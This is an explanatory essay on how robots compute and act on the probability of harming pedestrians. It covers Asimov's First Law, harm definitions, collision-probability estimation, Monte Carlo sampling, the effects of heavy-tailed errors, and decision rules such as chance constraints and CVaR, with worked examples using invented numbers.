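# Estimating the probability of harm for a robot: whether a calculated risk can support safe action

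## What it means to put a number on harm

Delivery robots, warehouse vehicles and driverless cars all have to move without knowing exactly what the people around them will do next. One way to handle this is to compute the probability that each possible movement will injure someone, and to use that probability in choosing how to move. A computer can calculate the probability to many decimal places, but that precision doesn't make it reliable. People were worrying about whether to trust such calculations before these robots existed, in the science fiction that gave robotics its best-known safety rule.

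### The First Law and the gamma field

The American writer Isaac Asimov formulated his three Laws of Robotics in 1940. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to stand by while one comes to harm. It takes priority over the Second Law, which requires a robot to obey orders, and the Third, which requires it to protect itself. The First Law does not account for probability. Read literally, it gives a robot no way to distinguish a near-certain death from a one-in-a-million chance of a graze, because both are harms that the robot might prevent.

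Asimov's story "Little Lost Robot", in *I, Robot* (1950), is about this problem. Technicians at a research base sometimes have to stand in a weak field of gamma rays. Half an hour of exposure does them no harm, but the nearest robot runs in and drags the man out. If the field is a little stronger, it destroys the robot's brain on the way. When the technicians argue with the robots, the robots reply that the man might forget the time and stay an hour. The general in charge calls this a "wild off-chance", but ordering the robots to stay out doesn't work, because the Second Law ranks below the First. So the manufacturer supplies a few robots with a shortened First Law, "No robot may harm a human being", which removes the duty to rescue.

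The robots' worry has some basis, because people do forget the time. But the robots have no way to treat the forgetting as too unlikely to act on. Shortening the law to fix this removes protection against much more than unlikely harm. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, points out that a robot under the shortened law could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then change its mind and let the weight hit him.

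In the story, Calvin asks the company's mathematician, Peter Bogert, how likely the modified robots are to do anything of that kind. He reports a "very small chance of breakdown" in extreme circumstances, which he thinks are unlikely to occur, and refuses to show her the analysis. Shortly afterwards, one of the modified robots tries to attack her. One bad outcome doesn't refute a small probability, but Bogert's estimate depended on extreme circumstances being unlikely. This robot was arguably in such circumstances already, since it had spent about a week in hiding after a technician swore at it and told it to lose itself.

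Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats the stories as a thought experiment for people who build real systems. He notes that a robot in them often cannot act without some risk to a human, so it has to judge how much risk is tolerable. He finds the stories inconsistent, both with each other and with the wording of the First Law, about how a robot should weigh a likely small harm to one person against an unlikely grave harm to another. In a late novel, one of Asimov's robots claims that the First Law deals with "specific individuals and certainties". Clarke attributes this to poetic licence, because harm to individuals also involves probabilities. He adds that most probabilities used in decision models are estimates based on someone's judgment, and that a robot's would be too.

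### From a law to a planning problem

In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni (1994) turned the law into four research questions. How should one formalise harm? How can a machine avoid it "in a computationally tractable manner", meaning without the computing time becoming impractical as the problem grows? What should the machine do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? When should it stop a person from harming herself? In one example, a robot told to fill a pothole does so but leaves the steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a program told to free some disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

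Their main device is a constraint called *dont-disturb*. The user writes down a condition C, for instance that every file either has a backup on tape or still exists. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if every instance of C that was true at the start is still true after each step. In symbols, for every step j and every way θ of filling in C's variables with particular objects:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

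where W₀ describes the world at the start, Wⱼ describes it after step j, and ⊨ means that the description on the left guarantees the statement on the right. The machine needn't repair damage that was there before it arrived. It must not add any.

Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. If an effect conflicts with a constraint, the planner can establish that the supposed damage was already present, prevent the circumstances in which the action has that effect, bring about another fact that makes the effect harmless, or refuse the action. In the disk example, the file exists and deletion always removes it, which rules out the first two options, so the program must either copy the file to tape first or leave it alone. The check takes little computation, and the amount grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size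 of the constraints.

Weld and Etzioni considered giving the machine a utility function, which would score every state of the world and let the machine trade one harm off against another. They set the idea aside because a planner looking for the best plan may have to examine every plan, while one that only has to respect constraints can stop at the first acceptable plan.

That simplicity depends on three strong assumptions: the machine has complete and correct knowledge of the starting state, nothing else changes the world, and every action has fully predictable effects. Under those conditions, each harm has a probability of either zero or one, so nobody has to estimate it. A single pedestrian breaks all three assumptions. If the designer then keeps the constraint unchanged, the planner must refuse every action that could conceivably hurt the pedestrian, which is the same problem as in the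 gamma field. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how small a probability counts as zero. Weld and Etzioni anticipated part of this problem. They warned that a machine with a duty to prevent harm in a world it only partly knows might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers. Near the end of the paper, they ask how to weaken the assumptions and call this their most important open question.

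### Two routes past a pedestrian

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of a proposed law on machinery, gives almost the same definition, "a potential source of injury or damage to health". *Harm* is the injury or damage itself, *severity* is how bad it is, and *probability* is how likely it is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *expected harm* of an action is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, added up over all the outcomes.

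"Risk" is a more ambiguous word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five widely used technical meanings. One is the probability of an unwanted event. Another is that probability multiplied by the event's severity, a usage that entered risk analysis with a 1975 American study of reactor safety and is now standard in many disciplines. One action can be riskier than another in the first sense but less risky in the second.

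Suppose a delivery robot has to get past a pedestrian. The fast route takes it by her at speed on the open side of the pavement. On the slow route it creeps through the gap between her and a shop front, where a bump is likelier but will rarely be more than a bump. Score a bruise as 1 and a broken bone as 100, and take these invented probabilities:

| Route | Bruise (severity 1) | Broken bone (severity 100) | Probability of any harm | Expected harm |
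|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 0.012 |
| Slow | 0.003 | 0.000001 | 0.003001 | 0.0031 |

A robot that minimises the probability of harm takes the fast route, while one that minimises expected harm takes the slow route, which has about a quarter of the fast route's expected harm. Which quantity the robot should minimise, or whether it should just keep one of them under a limit, depends on the decision rule. The choice of route also depends on the score of 100, which did not come from a sensor. If a broken bone counts as less than about ten bruises, the fast route is better on both measures.

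Adding up expected harm also hides who gets hurt. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) compares a policy that is certain to harm one person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The total expected harm is the same, but most people feel quite differently about the two policies. Similarly, a robot that brushes past the same elderly neighbour every morning has the same total as one that spreads its passes over the whole town.

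Estimating harm also requires deciding what counts as harm, which philosophers have struggled to define. Beckers and colleagues quote one, Bradley, who calls the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it. The difficulty is deciding what to compare the harm with. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) groups formal definitions into two families. On a counterfactual definition, a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it. On a causal definition, the decision has to be a cause of the harm.

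Beckers and colleagues belong to the causal family. They measure harm as a shortfall from a default, the level of wellbeing that the person could normally count on. If d is the default, u the person's actual wellbeing and u′ her wellbeing under some alternative action, then the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

provided that the action, rather than the alternative, caused the outcome. The harm of the action overall is the largest such figure across the alternatives.

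Suppose being unhurt is worth 0, which is also the default, a bruise is worth −1 and a broken bone −100. A robot shoves a pedestrian out of the path of a van, bruising her but saving her from a broken leg. The formula gives min(0, −100) − (−1) = −99, which counts as zero harm. But if the robot could have called out in time and left her unhurt, the same shove has a harm of 1. To calculate the harm of its action, the robot therefore needs a model of what would have happened if it had done something else.

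The choice of definition also changes the totals. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, while another cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Under an earlier counterfactual definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, the first harms 16% and the second harms 20%.

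Working robots mostly compute something easier than harm, usually the probability of a collision. This is often a sensible stand-in, but it doesn't measure harm itself. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from a centre for rescue robotics, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed the First Law because it avoided people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat.

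### Four distinctions

A long decimal is often long only because the number is small, even though the extra digits make it look exact. Decimal places are the digits after the point, while significant figures are the digits from the first non-zero one onwards. The number 0.0000021 has seven decimal places but only two significant figures, so it is no more precise, relative to its size, than 0.21.

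Precision, or how finely a number is stated, is also different from calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match what happens. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% probability, about 10% of them happen. If a robot estimates the probability of harm at 0.00213 before each of 100,000 passes, and 2,000 of them hurt someone, its estimate is precise but too low by a factor of nearly ten. A rougher estimate of about two in a hundred would have been correct.

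The probability that one action causes harm (the per-action risk) can differ greatly from the rate at which a fleet causes harm over its service life (the long-run rate). In Asimov's story, the general cites a long-run record of two accidents since the work began, neither fatal, while the robots are thinking about one man in one field, and both can be right. A low per-action risk can also add up to frequent harm across a fleet. If each pass has a 0.0001 chance of breaking a bone, a fleet that makes a thousand passes a day will break a bone about every ten days.

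The last distinction is between chance in the world and ignorance about it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who doesn't know whether the grass snake is poisonous is uncertain, but she runs no risk of poisoning because the snake has no poison. Likewise, a child is either standing behind the parked van or not, and a robot's estimate of 30% describes the robot's information. A look from a better angle could move that estimate to nearly 0% or nearly 100%. But looking harder won't reduce the variation in the robot's stopping distance on wet leaves. Only better brakes or a lower speed will.

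In practice, a single number for a robot's risk mixes the two, and the probabilities themselves are also uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, strictly speaking, only textbook dice and coins have probabilities known for certain; in other cases, treating a probability as known is a decision to simplify. This is reasonable for the failure rate of a component with a long, well-documented history, but much less so for an expert's guess about a new type of component. The entry also describes a factory hall with three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these probabilities gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail, but this assumes that the failures are independent, and a single fire or maintenance mistake can disable all three.

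The multiplication is correct, but the figure is wrong because it assumes that the valves fail independently, and nothing in the result shows that assumption. A robot's estimate depends on similar assumptions about its sensors, its brakes and the person in front of it. The robot has to act on some estimates, or it will keep dragging technicians out of harmless radiation, but if it acts on all of them it will trust figures like the one in a billion. When is a computed probability of harm good enough to act on?

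## How a robot computes the probability of harm

To estimate the harm an action might do, a robot locates the people near it, predicts where they will go, compares those predictions with its own planned path, and then estimates how badly a collision would injure them. In *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds*, Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) ran all of this calculation except the injury estimate on a small wheeled robot driving among five pedestrians.

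In a simpler case, a robot drives at 1.6 m/s down a corridor 3.2 m wide. The width comes from *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), in which ten young men took turns walking towards a robot; the other figures are invented unless a source is given. A pedestrian is walking towards the robot at 1.5 m/s from 6.2 m away, so the two will draw level in two seconds. Both are modelled as circles with a radius of 0.3 m, so they collide if their centres come within 0.6 m of each other.

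### From a sensor reading to a belief

No sensor gives a person's position exactly. The robot therefore keeps a probability distribution over the places she might be, which roboticists call a belief, and updates it with each new reading using Bayes' rule:

P(x | z) = P(z | x) × P(x) / P(z)

Here x is her position and z is the reading. P(x) is the belief before the reading, P(z | x) is how likely that reading would be if she were at x, and dividing by P(z) makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

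In the corridor, what matters is the sideways distance between the two centres. Suppose earlier tracking puts it at 1.16 m with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 0.20 m, and a new laser reading puts it at 0.91 m with a standard deviation of 0.15 m. If both errors follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average in which the more accurate source counts for more. The weights come out at 0.36 and 0.64:

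0.36 × 1.16 + 0.64 × 0.91 = 1.00 m

The new standard deviation is 0.12 m, smaller than either of the old ones. That improvement depends on the two errors being independent. If a crooked laser mount had shifted both estimates in the same direction, the formula would still give 0.12 m, which would understate the uncertainty.

A Kalman filter repeats this update with every reading and predicts the person's movement between readings. Trevisan and colleagues used one to estimate the pedestrians' velocities, but their position readings came from a motion-capture system in the arena, which a delivery robot on a pavement wouldn't have.

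### Predicting where she will be

The simplest prediction is that she keeps walking at her present velocity. Suppose the robot estimates her sideways speed as zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08 m/s. Over two seconds, that error grows to 0.16 m. Independent errors combine through their squares, so the uncertainty about her sideways position when they draw level is

√(0.12² + 0.16²) = 0.20 m

Planners do the same thing in two dimensions with matrices. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) uses the standard form:

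Σₜ₊₁ = F Σₜ Fᵀ + Q

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variances (squared standard deviations) and covariances. F moves the pedestrian's predicted state forward by one time step, and Q adds uncertainty because she may change course. The corridor example sets Q to zero, which assumes that she keeps to her current course.

A single bell curve, or Gaussian, also can't describe someone who might go either left or right round a pillar, because its peak would be at the pillar. Trevisan and colleagues use a weighted mixture of Gaussians for such cases. In one of their simulations, pedestrians had a 2.5% chance of turning diagonally at each time step, and the planner assigned probabilities to four possible routes for each pedestrian.

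### From overlap to injury

The robot now compares its planned path with the prediction. If it drives straight on, the expected distance between the centres is 1.00 m, and a collision happens if the distance is below 0.60 m. The margin is 0.40 m, or two standard deviations. A Gaussian variable falls at least that far below its mean with probability 0.0228, so the pass has a 2.3% chance of ending in a collision.

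In two dimensions, the planner has to add up the pedestrian's probability density over the whole circle in which the bodies would touch. If there are several pedestrians, it usually combines their separate collision probabilities like this:

P(at least one collision) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

This treats the pedestrians as moving independently, which a couple holding hands do not.

Adding up the density takes time, so some planners use shortcuts. *Tight Collision Probability for UAV Motion Planning in Uncertain Environment* (2023) reviews these shortcuts and reports that they usually produce large errors. One multiplies the density at the robot's centre by the robot's size. In the corridor, where the collision zone is 1.2 m wide, this would give about 0.000009, roughly 2,500 times too low, because the density rises steeply between the robot's centre and the edge of the zone. Another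 uses the highest density in the zone, which is at its edge, and would give 0.32. This is about fourteen times too high, but it errs on the safe side.

The collision probability also depends heavily on the choice of Q. Trevisan and colleagues gave each pedestrian's velocity a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s in their simulations and 0.1 m/s in the arena. Replacing the steady sideways drift in the corridor with a new random velocity error every 0.2 seconds would give a collision probability of 3.7% with the larger standard deviation and 0.16% with the smaller one.

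A robot can calculate expected harm by combining the probability of a collision with an estimate of its severity. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a mobility robot into crash-test dummies. They used the forces on the adult dummy's leg to estimate the probability of a broken shin bone, which was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s. The robot weighed 133 kg with a dummy passenger aboard, but in their simulations of head impacts, additional mass above 20 kg made little difference.

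The robot and the pedestrian in the corridor are closing at 3.1 m/s, so the probability of a broken shin is 0.0228 × 0.332 = 0.0076, or about one in 130 passes. If a broken bone again scores 100 and a bruise 1, and every other collision causes a bruise, the expected harm is

0.0228 × (0.332 × 100 + 0.668 × 1) ≈ 0.77

If the robot stops immediately instead, the pedestrian would reach it at 1.5 m/s, and a collision would be less than half as likely to cause a fracture. But she would take 4.1 seconds to get there, and by then the uncertainty about her sideways position would have grown to 0.35 m. The calculated collision probability rises to 12.8% and the expected harm to about 2.0, more than twice the expected harm of driving on.

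That absurd result comes from the prediction model, which has her walking for four seconds without looking up and leaves out the new readings the robot would take in that time. Real people also step aside. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot*, the experimenters asked participants to treat the robot like a bicycle on a pavement, so that both sides would give way. A model built on those trials would rightly give a lower risk for healthy young men who had been told what to do, but it could be badly wrong about someone looking at her phone.

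The severity figure also depends on who is hit. Paez-Granados and Billard used one adult dummy, the size of an average American man, and note that a woman over 70 would have 1.89 times the fracture risk of a man under 40. That would raise a 33% risk to about 63%. A fall after the collision can be worse than the collision. In half of the 14 trials with the child dummy, the impact with the ground would probably have caused a serious head injury. The trials could not show how often a real person would fall, because a dummy doesn't try to keep its balance.

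Other researchers measure severity differently. *Crowd against the machine* (2021), a simulation benchmark for robots in crowds, uses the energy that a collision can absorb:

ΔE = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m(person) + 1/m(robot)

The person's mass in this formula is the effective mass of the body part hit, about 13 kg for the lower leg. With a 20 kg robot, the energy is 38 joules at 3.1 m/s and 9 joules at 1.5 m/s. Slowing from the higher speed to the lower one cuts the severity by a factor of more than four on the energy scale but only about two on the fracture curve, so a planner using energy would accept a longer delay to go slowly. For cars, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) scores harm from 0 to 1 using a curve fitted to American crash reports.

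All these scales cover only collisions. Ertle (2013), in *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, pointed out hazards that arise when an object the robot is handling interacts with something nearby. If a robot puts a plastic bowl on a hot stove, a collision calculation would give the action a risk of zero because the robot hits nobody.

### Counting sampled futures

The probability of a collision in the corridor has a simple formula because every error is Gaussian. When the errors don't allow a simple formula, a robot can estimate the probability with the Monte Carlo method, which generates random futures and counts how many contain a collision.

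For the corridor, the program draws a starting distance from a Gaussian with mean 1.00 m and standard deviation 0.12 m, then a sideways speed from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.08 m/s. In one draw, the pedestrian might start at 0.93 m and drift towards the robot at 0.19 m/s. After two seconds, the distance is 0.55 m, which counts as a collision. In another, the pedestrian might start at 1.08 m and drift away at 0.03 m/s. The distance is then 1.14 m after two seconds, which counts as a miss. In 10,000 draws, about 228 should be collisions. If the program also draws an injury for each collision, about 76 of the collisions should break a bone.

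The count varies from run to run, typically by about 15 either way, so an estimate from 10,000 draws might be 0.0213 or 0.0243. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, give the relative error for a small probability p and m samples as roughly 1/√(mp), so it grows as collisions get rarer. They reduce this error with importance sampling, which pushes the simulated robot towards the obstacles so that it collides often, then weights each path to correct for the push. With this and a second correction, about 2,000 sampled paths were enough to estimate risks of around 1%.

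A planner also has to compute collision probabilities for many candidate paths. Trevisan and colleagues compare 400 paths at 20 future moments, so they need 8,000 probabilities every time the robot replans. To save time, they scatter 20,000 random points over the area that all the paths cover at a given moment, compute the probability density of the pedestrians' positions at each point once, and reuse those values for every path. This shortcut wrongly put the risk below their 5% limit less than 2% of the time when checked against an exact calculation.

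More samples bring the estimate closer to the probability that the model implies, but they can't correct errors in the model. The corridor program doesn't include pedestrians who stop to tie a shoelace, so even a million draws from it wouldn't produce one.

### Combining risks along a path

A planner doesn't usually know in advance which moment will be the dangerous one, so it computes a collision probability at many moments and then combines them. The simplest way is to add them up. If Aᵢ is a collision at moment i, Boole's inequality guarantees that

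P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ)

Any future with a collision at one of these moments adds to the sum at least once, so the sum can't be too low. But it can be much too high, because a future in which the bodies overlap at five moments adds to it five times.

The true probability of a collision during the whole pass in the corridor is 2.3%. If the planner checks for overlap every 0.02 seconds, the overlap probabilities at each check add up to about 19%. If it checks every 0.002 seconds, they add up to 188%, which can't be a probability. The sum is the expected number of checks at which the bodies overlap. At the 0.002-second spacing, a typical future with a collision has about 80 such checks, so the sum counts that future about 80 times.

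Checking less often can instead make the estimate too low. With checks every 0.2 seconds, the closest approach may fall between two checks, and the sum is then only 1.5%. Boole's inequality covers only collisions at the moments checked, not those in between.

Some planners instead multiply the chances of avoiding a collision at each moment, as though the moments were independent. This keeps the estimated risk below 100%, but the estimate still rises sharply with more frequent checks, from 17% for the 0.02-second checks to 85% for the 0.002-second ones. Janson and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots steering past fixed obstacles. In one set of runs, the true risk averaged 1.01%, while addition gave 22.67% and multiplication gave 20.35%. A planner with a 1% limit would have rejected those paths although they were about as safe as it required. In a tight space, it might have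 found no acceptable path. Janson and colleagues still think the simple methods can be useful for ranking paths, since a path with a higher estimate is often riskier.

*Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) keeps the sum but moves some of the permitted risk from easy parts of the path to hard ones, so that less of it goes unused. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) multiplies probability by harm at each moment and keeps only the largest result. This works well for a single pass like the one in the corridor, but on a route with ten bottlenecks, each with an independent 1% collision risk, the largest figure is 1% while the chance of at least one collision is 9.6%.

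The exact method multiplies the chance that the robot gets through the first moment without a collision by the chance that it gets through the second given that it got through the first, and so on. *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation for Pedestrian Navigation* (2025) does something similar with a survival function, which gives less weight to later collisions because an earlier one may already have happened. But the conditional probabilities are hard to compute. A common approximation gave a collision probability of 2.04% in runs where the true figure was 1.01%.

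Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning*, built a general definition of risk on this conditional rule. They define the risk of a path as the probability that the robot fails to finish it. If the path P consists of states s₀ to sₙ, and rₖ is the probability that the kth source of danger stops the robot at a given state, then

risk(P) = 1 − ∏ᵢ ∏ₖ (1 − rₖ(s₀, …, sᵢ))

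Each rₖ depends on the robot's whole route up to that state. Some dangers, such as a nearby wall, depend only on the robot's current location, but the danger of a sharp turn depends on its last few movements, and the danger of a tangled tether can depend on everywhere it has been. The safest route to a far room may therefore pass through a doorway without following the safest route to that doorway. Ordinary route-finding methods can miss such a route because they build long routes out of the best short ones. The planner of Xiao and colleagues looks two steps back, which handles turns but can't guarantee the safest route for a robot with a tether.

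The formula still assumes that the different dangers at a given state are independent once the route is fixed. It also needs a value for every rₖ, and *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework* (2019), which sets out the same definition, leaves more precise values to future work. In *Explicit Motion Risk Representation* (2019), Xiao, Dufek and Murphy more cautiously treat risk only as an index for ranking paths, and they warn readers not to draw conclusions about probability from it. Both versions count only harm to the robot's mission, so knocking over a pedestrian doesn't count as harm if the robot still finishes its path.

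### Robots that learn to predict

Many current robots replace part of this calculation with a trained neural network. The network may do only the prediction. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, it outputs a most likely path for each road user with a Gaussian spread around it, and the overlap and severity steps stay the same. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* predicts each pedestrian's path from a goal, adds the spread with the covariance formula, and includes the robot's uncertainty about its own position. It both penalizes the resulting collision probability and sets a limit on it.

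*Don't Risk It!* (2026) describes a network that takes laser scanner readings and a path the robot is considering, and outputs samples of the minimum clearance, which is the closest the robot might come to a person on that path. The share of samples with zero clearance could serve as a collision probability. Training the network with extra terms for collision risk brought its samples closer to the true minimum clearance than ordinary training did. But the test scored only the best of several samples, and a network with widely scattered samples can do well on such a test. The result therefore doesn't show that clearances with a predicted probability of 5% occur 5% of the time.

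Other robots have no separate prediction step. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, describes policies that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movements. Such a policy can work without producing a probability of collision, so a designer who wants one has to train the policy to output it or add a separate component. Learning doesn't remove the uncertainty in the sensor readings either. Gao and colleagues point out that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

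### What two centimetres can do

A 2.3% chance of collision is far too high for a robot that passes people all day. If the robot in the corridor moves over so that the centres are expected to pass 1.60 m apart, the margin becomes 1.00 m, or five standard deviations, and the probability of a collision falls to about 2.9 in ten million. The plain Monte Carlo program with 10,000 draws would almost certainly return an estimate of zero.

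If the true standard deviation is 0.22 m instead of 0.20 m, the margin is only 4.55 standard deviations and the probability is about 2.7 in a million, nearly ten times as high. In *How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017), the computer scientist Stefano Ermon warned that a car could make a fatal decision if it mistook a probability of 0.1 for 0.01, which is an error of about the same size.

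A 10% error in the standard deviation is easy to make. A robot makes one if it leaves out a 9 cm uncertainty about its own sideways position. An engineer might make one by estimating the standard deviation from 50 observed passes, since an estimate from so small a sample is typically off by about 10% even when the errors are Gaussian. At the original margin of two standard deviations, a 10% error would only have raised the risk from 2.3% to 3.5%. It matters more at larger margins because the Gaussian curve falls so steeply there. At five standard deviations, increasing the standard deviation by just 1% raises the probability by 29%. To justify the second digit in "2.9 in ten million", the engineer would need to know the standard deviation to within about a tenth of a millimetre.

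Janson and colleagues mention the same steepness as a convenience, because it lets a planner cut a small computed risk a great deal by moving slightly further from an obstacle. Whether the real risk falls as fast depends on whether the real errors are Gaussian. Student's t distribution has the same general shape but produces more extreme values. With four degrees of freedom (the setting that controls how heavy its tails are) and the same standard deviation, it gives these collision probabilities:

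| Distribution of errors | Margin 0.40 m | Margin 1.00 m | Margin 1.00 m, spread 10% larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.023 | 0.00000029 | 0.0000027 |
| Student's t | 0.024 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |

The two distributions give almost the same risk at the narrow margin, but at the wide margin the t distribution gives a risk about 3,700 times higher, roughly one collision in 950 passes. Its risk estimate is less sensitive to the spread, but that doesn't help an engineer who chose the wrong distribution. A few hundred recorded passes might not reveal the mistake, since most would fall in the middle, where the distributions are similar.

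Worse information can even lower the computed risk. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) describes this effect in satellite collision analysis, where specialists call it probability dilution. Suppose the pedestrian is in an open square and the robot's best estimate places her directly in its path. If the standard deviation of her sideways position is 0.2 m, the computed collision probability is 99.7%. If it is 2 m, the probability falls to 24%, because most of the places she might be are now outside the robot's path. At 10 m the probability is 4.8%, so a robot with a 5% limit would drive straight toward her estimated position.

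## Rules for acting on the estimate

The 5% limit in that example is a decision rule that sets which computed probabilities allow the robot to move. A different rule could have stopped the robot given the same estimate. A designer therefore has to choose a rule as well as an estimation method, and the common rules can lead to different actions even when every probability is correct.

### Four rules and three actions

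Suppose a delivery robot meets a pedestrian on a narrow pavement. It can pass her at speed with a wide gap, pass her slowly with a narrow gap, or stop and let her walk round it, though she might trip over it. Passing at speed is quickest and stopping is slowest. As before, a bruise scores 1 and a broken bone 100. A sprain scores 10. The probabilities are invented.

| Action | Possible injuries | Probability of any injury | Expected harm | CVaR (worst 5%) | Worst case |
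|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | broken bone 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.30 | 6.0 | 100 |
| Creep | bruise 0.30, broken bone 0.001 | 0.301 | 0.40 | 2.98 | 100 |
| Stop | sprain 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 10 | 10 |

A robot that minimises expected harm passes the pedestrian at speed, while one that minimises worst-case harm stops. The worst-case rule ignores probabilities, so its answer depends on which outcomes the designer listed. If the designer adds a one-in-a-billion chance that the pedestrian trips over the stopped robot and breaks a hip, all three actions have a worst-case harm of 100 and the rule can't rank them.

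A *chance constraint* allows an action only if the probability of a specified harm stays below a limit. The robot then takes the best allowed action, here the quickest. With a limit of 1% on any injury, only passing is allowed. With a limit of 0.2% on broken bones, passing is ruled out and the robot creeps. With a limit of 0.1% on any injury, no action is allowed. The constraint also doesn't depend on how bad a harm is once it counts toward the limit. If a collision at speed would kill the pedestrian, and a death scores 10,000, the expected harm of passing rises from 0.30 to 30, but passing still meets the 1% limit.

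*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst given fraction of outcomes. In 1,000 hypothetical encounters where the robot creeps, the worst 5% (50 encounters) contain one broken bone and 49 bruises, so the average loss is (100 + 49)/50 = 2.98. If the robot passes, the worst 50 contain three broken bones and 47 unhurt pedestrians, for an average of 6.0. If it stops, the worst 50 are all sprains. A robot that minimises this CVaR therefore creeps.

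Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give the general formula:

CVaR_β(X) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, X − z)] / β }

X is the harm, β is the fraction (here 0.05), E is the expected value and z is a threshold chosen to minimize the result. For creeping, the minimum is at z = 1, which gives 1 + (0.001 × 99)/0.05 = 2.98. That threshold is the *value at risk* (VaR), the lowest level of harm that the outcome exceeds with a probability of at most β. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) developed the formula for investment portfolios and showed that it also works on random samples, so a robot can apply it to its Monte Carlo draws. The popular shortcut of averaging every outcome at or above the VaR fails for a table like this one. It gives 1.33 because it includes all 300 of the 1,000 encounters that tie at exactly one bruise.

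The result also depends on β. At β = 1, CVaR equals expected harm, and as β approaches zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. With the numbers in the table, the robot passes if β is above about 20%, creeps if β is between about 1.1% and 20%, and stops if β is below about 1.1%.

CVaR can also serve as a limit. Akella and colleagues suggest using the negative of the robot's distance from an obstacle as the cost, so that a smaller gap means a higher cost. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (2025) shows how such a limit relates to a chance constraint. If the average of the worst 5% of cases is safe, the probability of an unsafe case is at most 5%, but the reverse doesn't always hold. The robot in the corridor, for example, had a 2.3% chance of collision, which meets a 5% chance constraint. But in the worst 5% of cases the two bodies overlapped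 by just over a centimetre on average, so a CVaR limit at the same level would reject the pass.

### What makes a risk measure sensible

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone look for principles that could determine which risk measure to use. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires the owner to pay a deposit to cover whatever costs the robot might cause. If Z is the uncertain cost, the deposit ρ(Z) is the agency's measure of the risk. They argue that any sensible deposit satisfies six axioms.

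| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A robot that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
| A2 Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A certain extra cost adds exactly that amount |
| A3 Positive homogeneity | ρ(bZ) = bρ(Z) for b ≥ 0 | Changing the currency changes nothing else |
| A4 Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two robots together need no more than two robots apart |
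| A5 Comonotone additivity | Equality in A4 if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | Robots that fail together don't offset each other |
| A6 Law invariance | Equal distributions have equal ρ | Only the costs and their probabilities matter |

A common measure in robotics, the mean cost plus a multiple of its variance, satisfies only A6. In one of their examples, a controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely outcomes, and a second controller has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The second controller's cost is never lower, but the first controller's low cost of 1 increases its variance. The first therefore scores 3.75 and the second 3.44, so the robot chooses the second.

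Entropic risk, which uses an exponential function to give extra weight to high costs, satisfies A1, A2 and A6. It has a setting meant to make a controller more cautious. *Risk-Averse Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Chapman, 2022) reports thermostat simulations in which turning that setting up could increase both the average cost and its variance.

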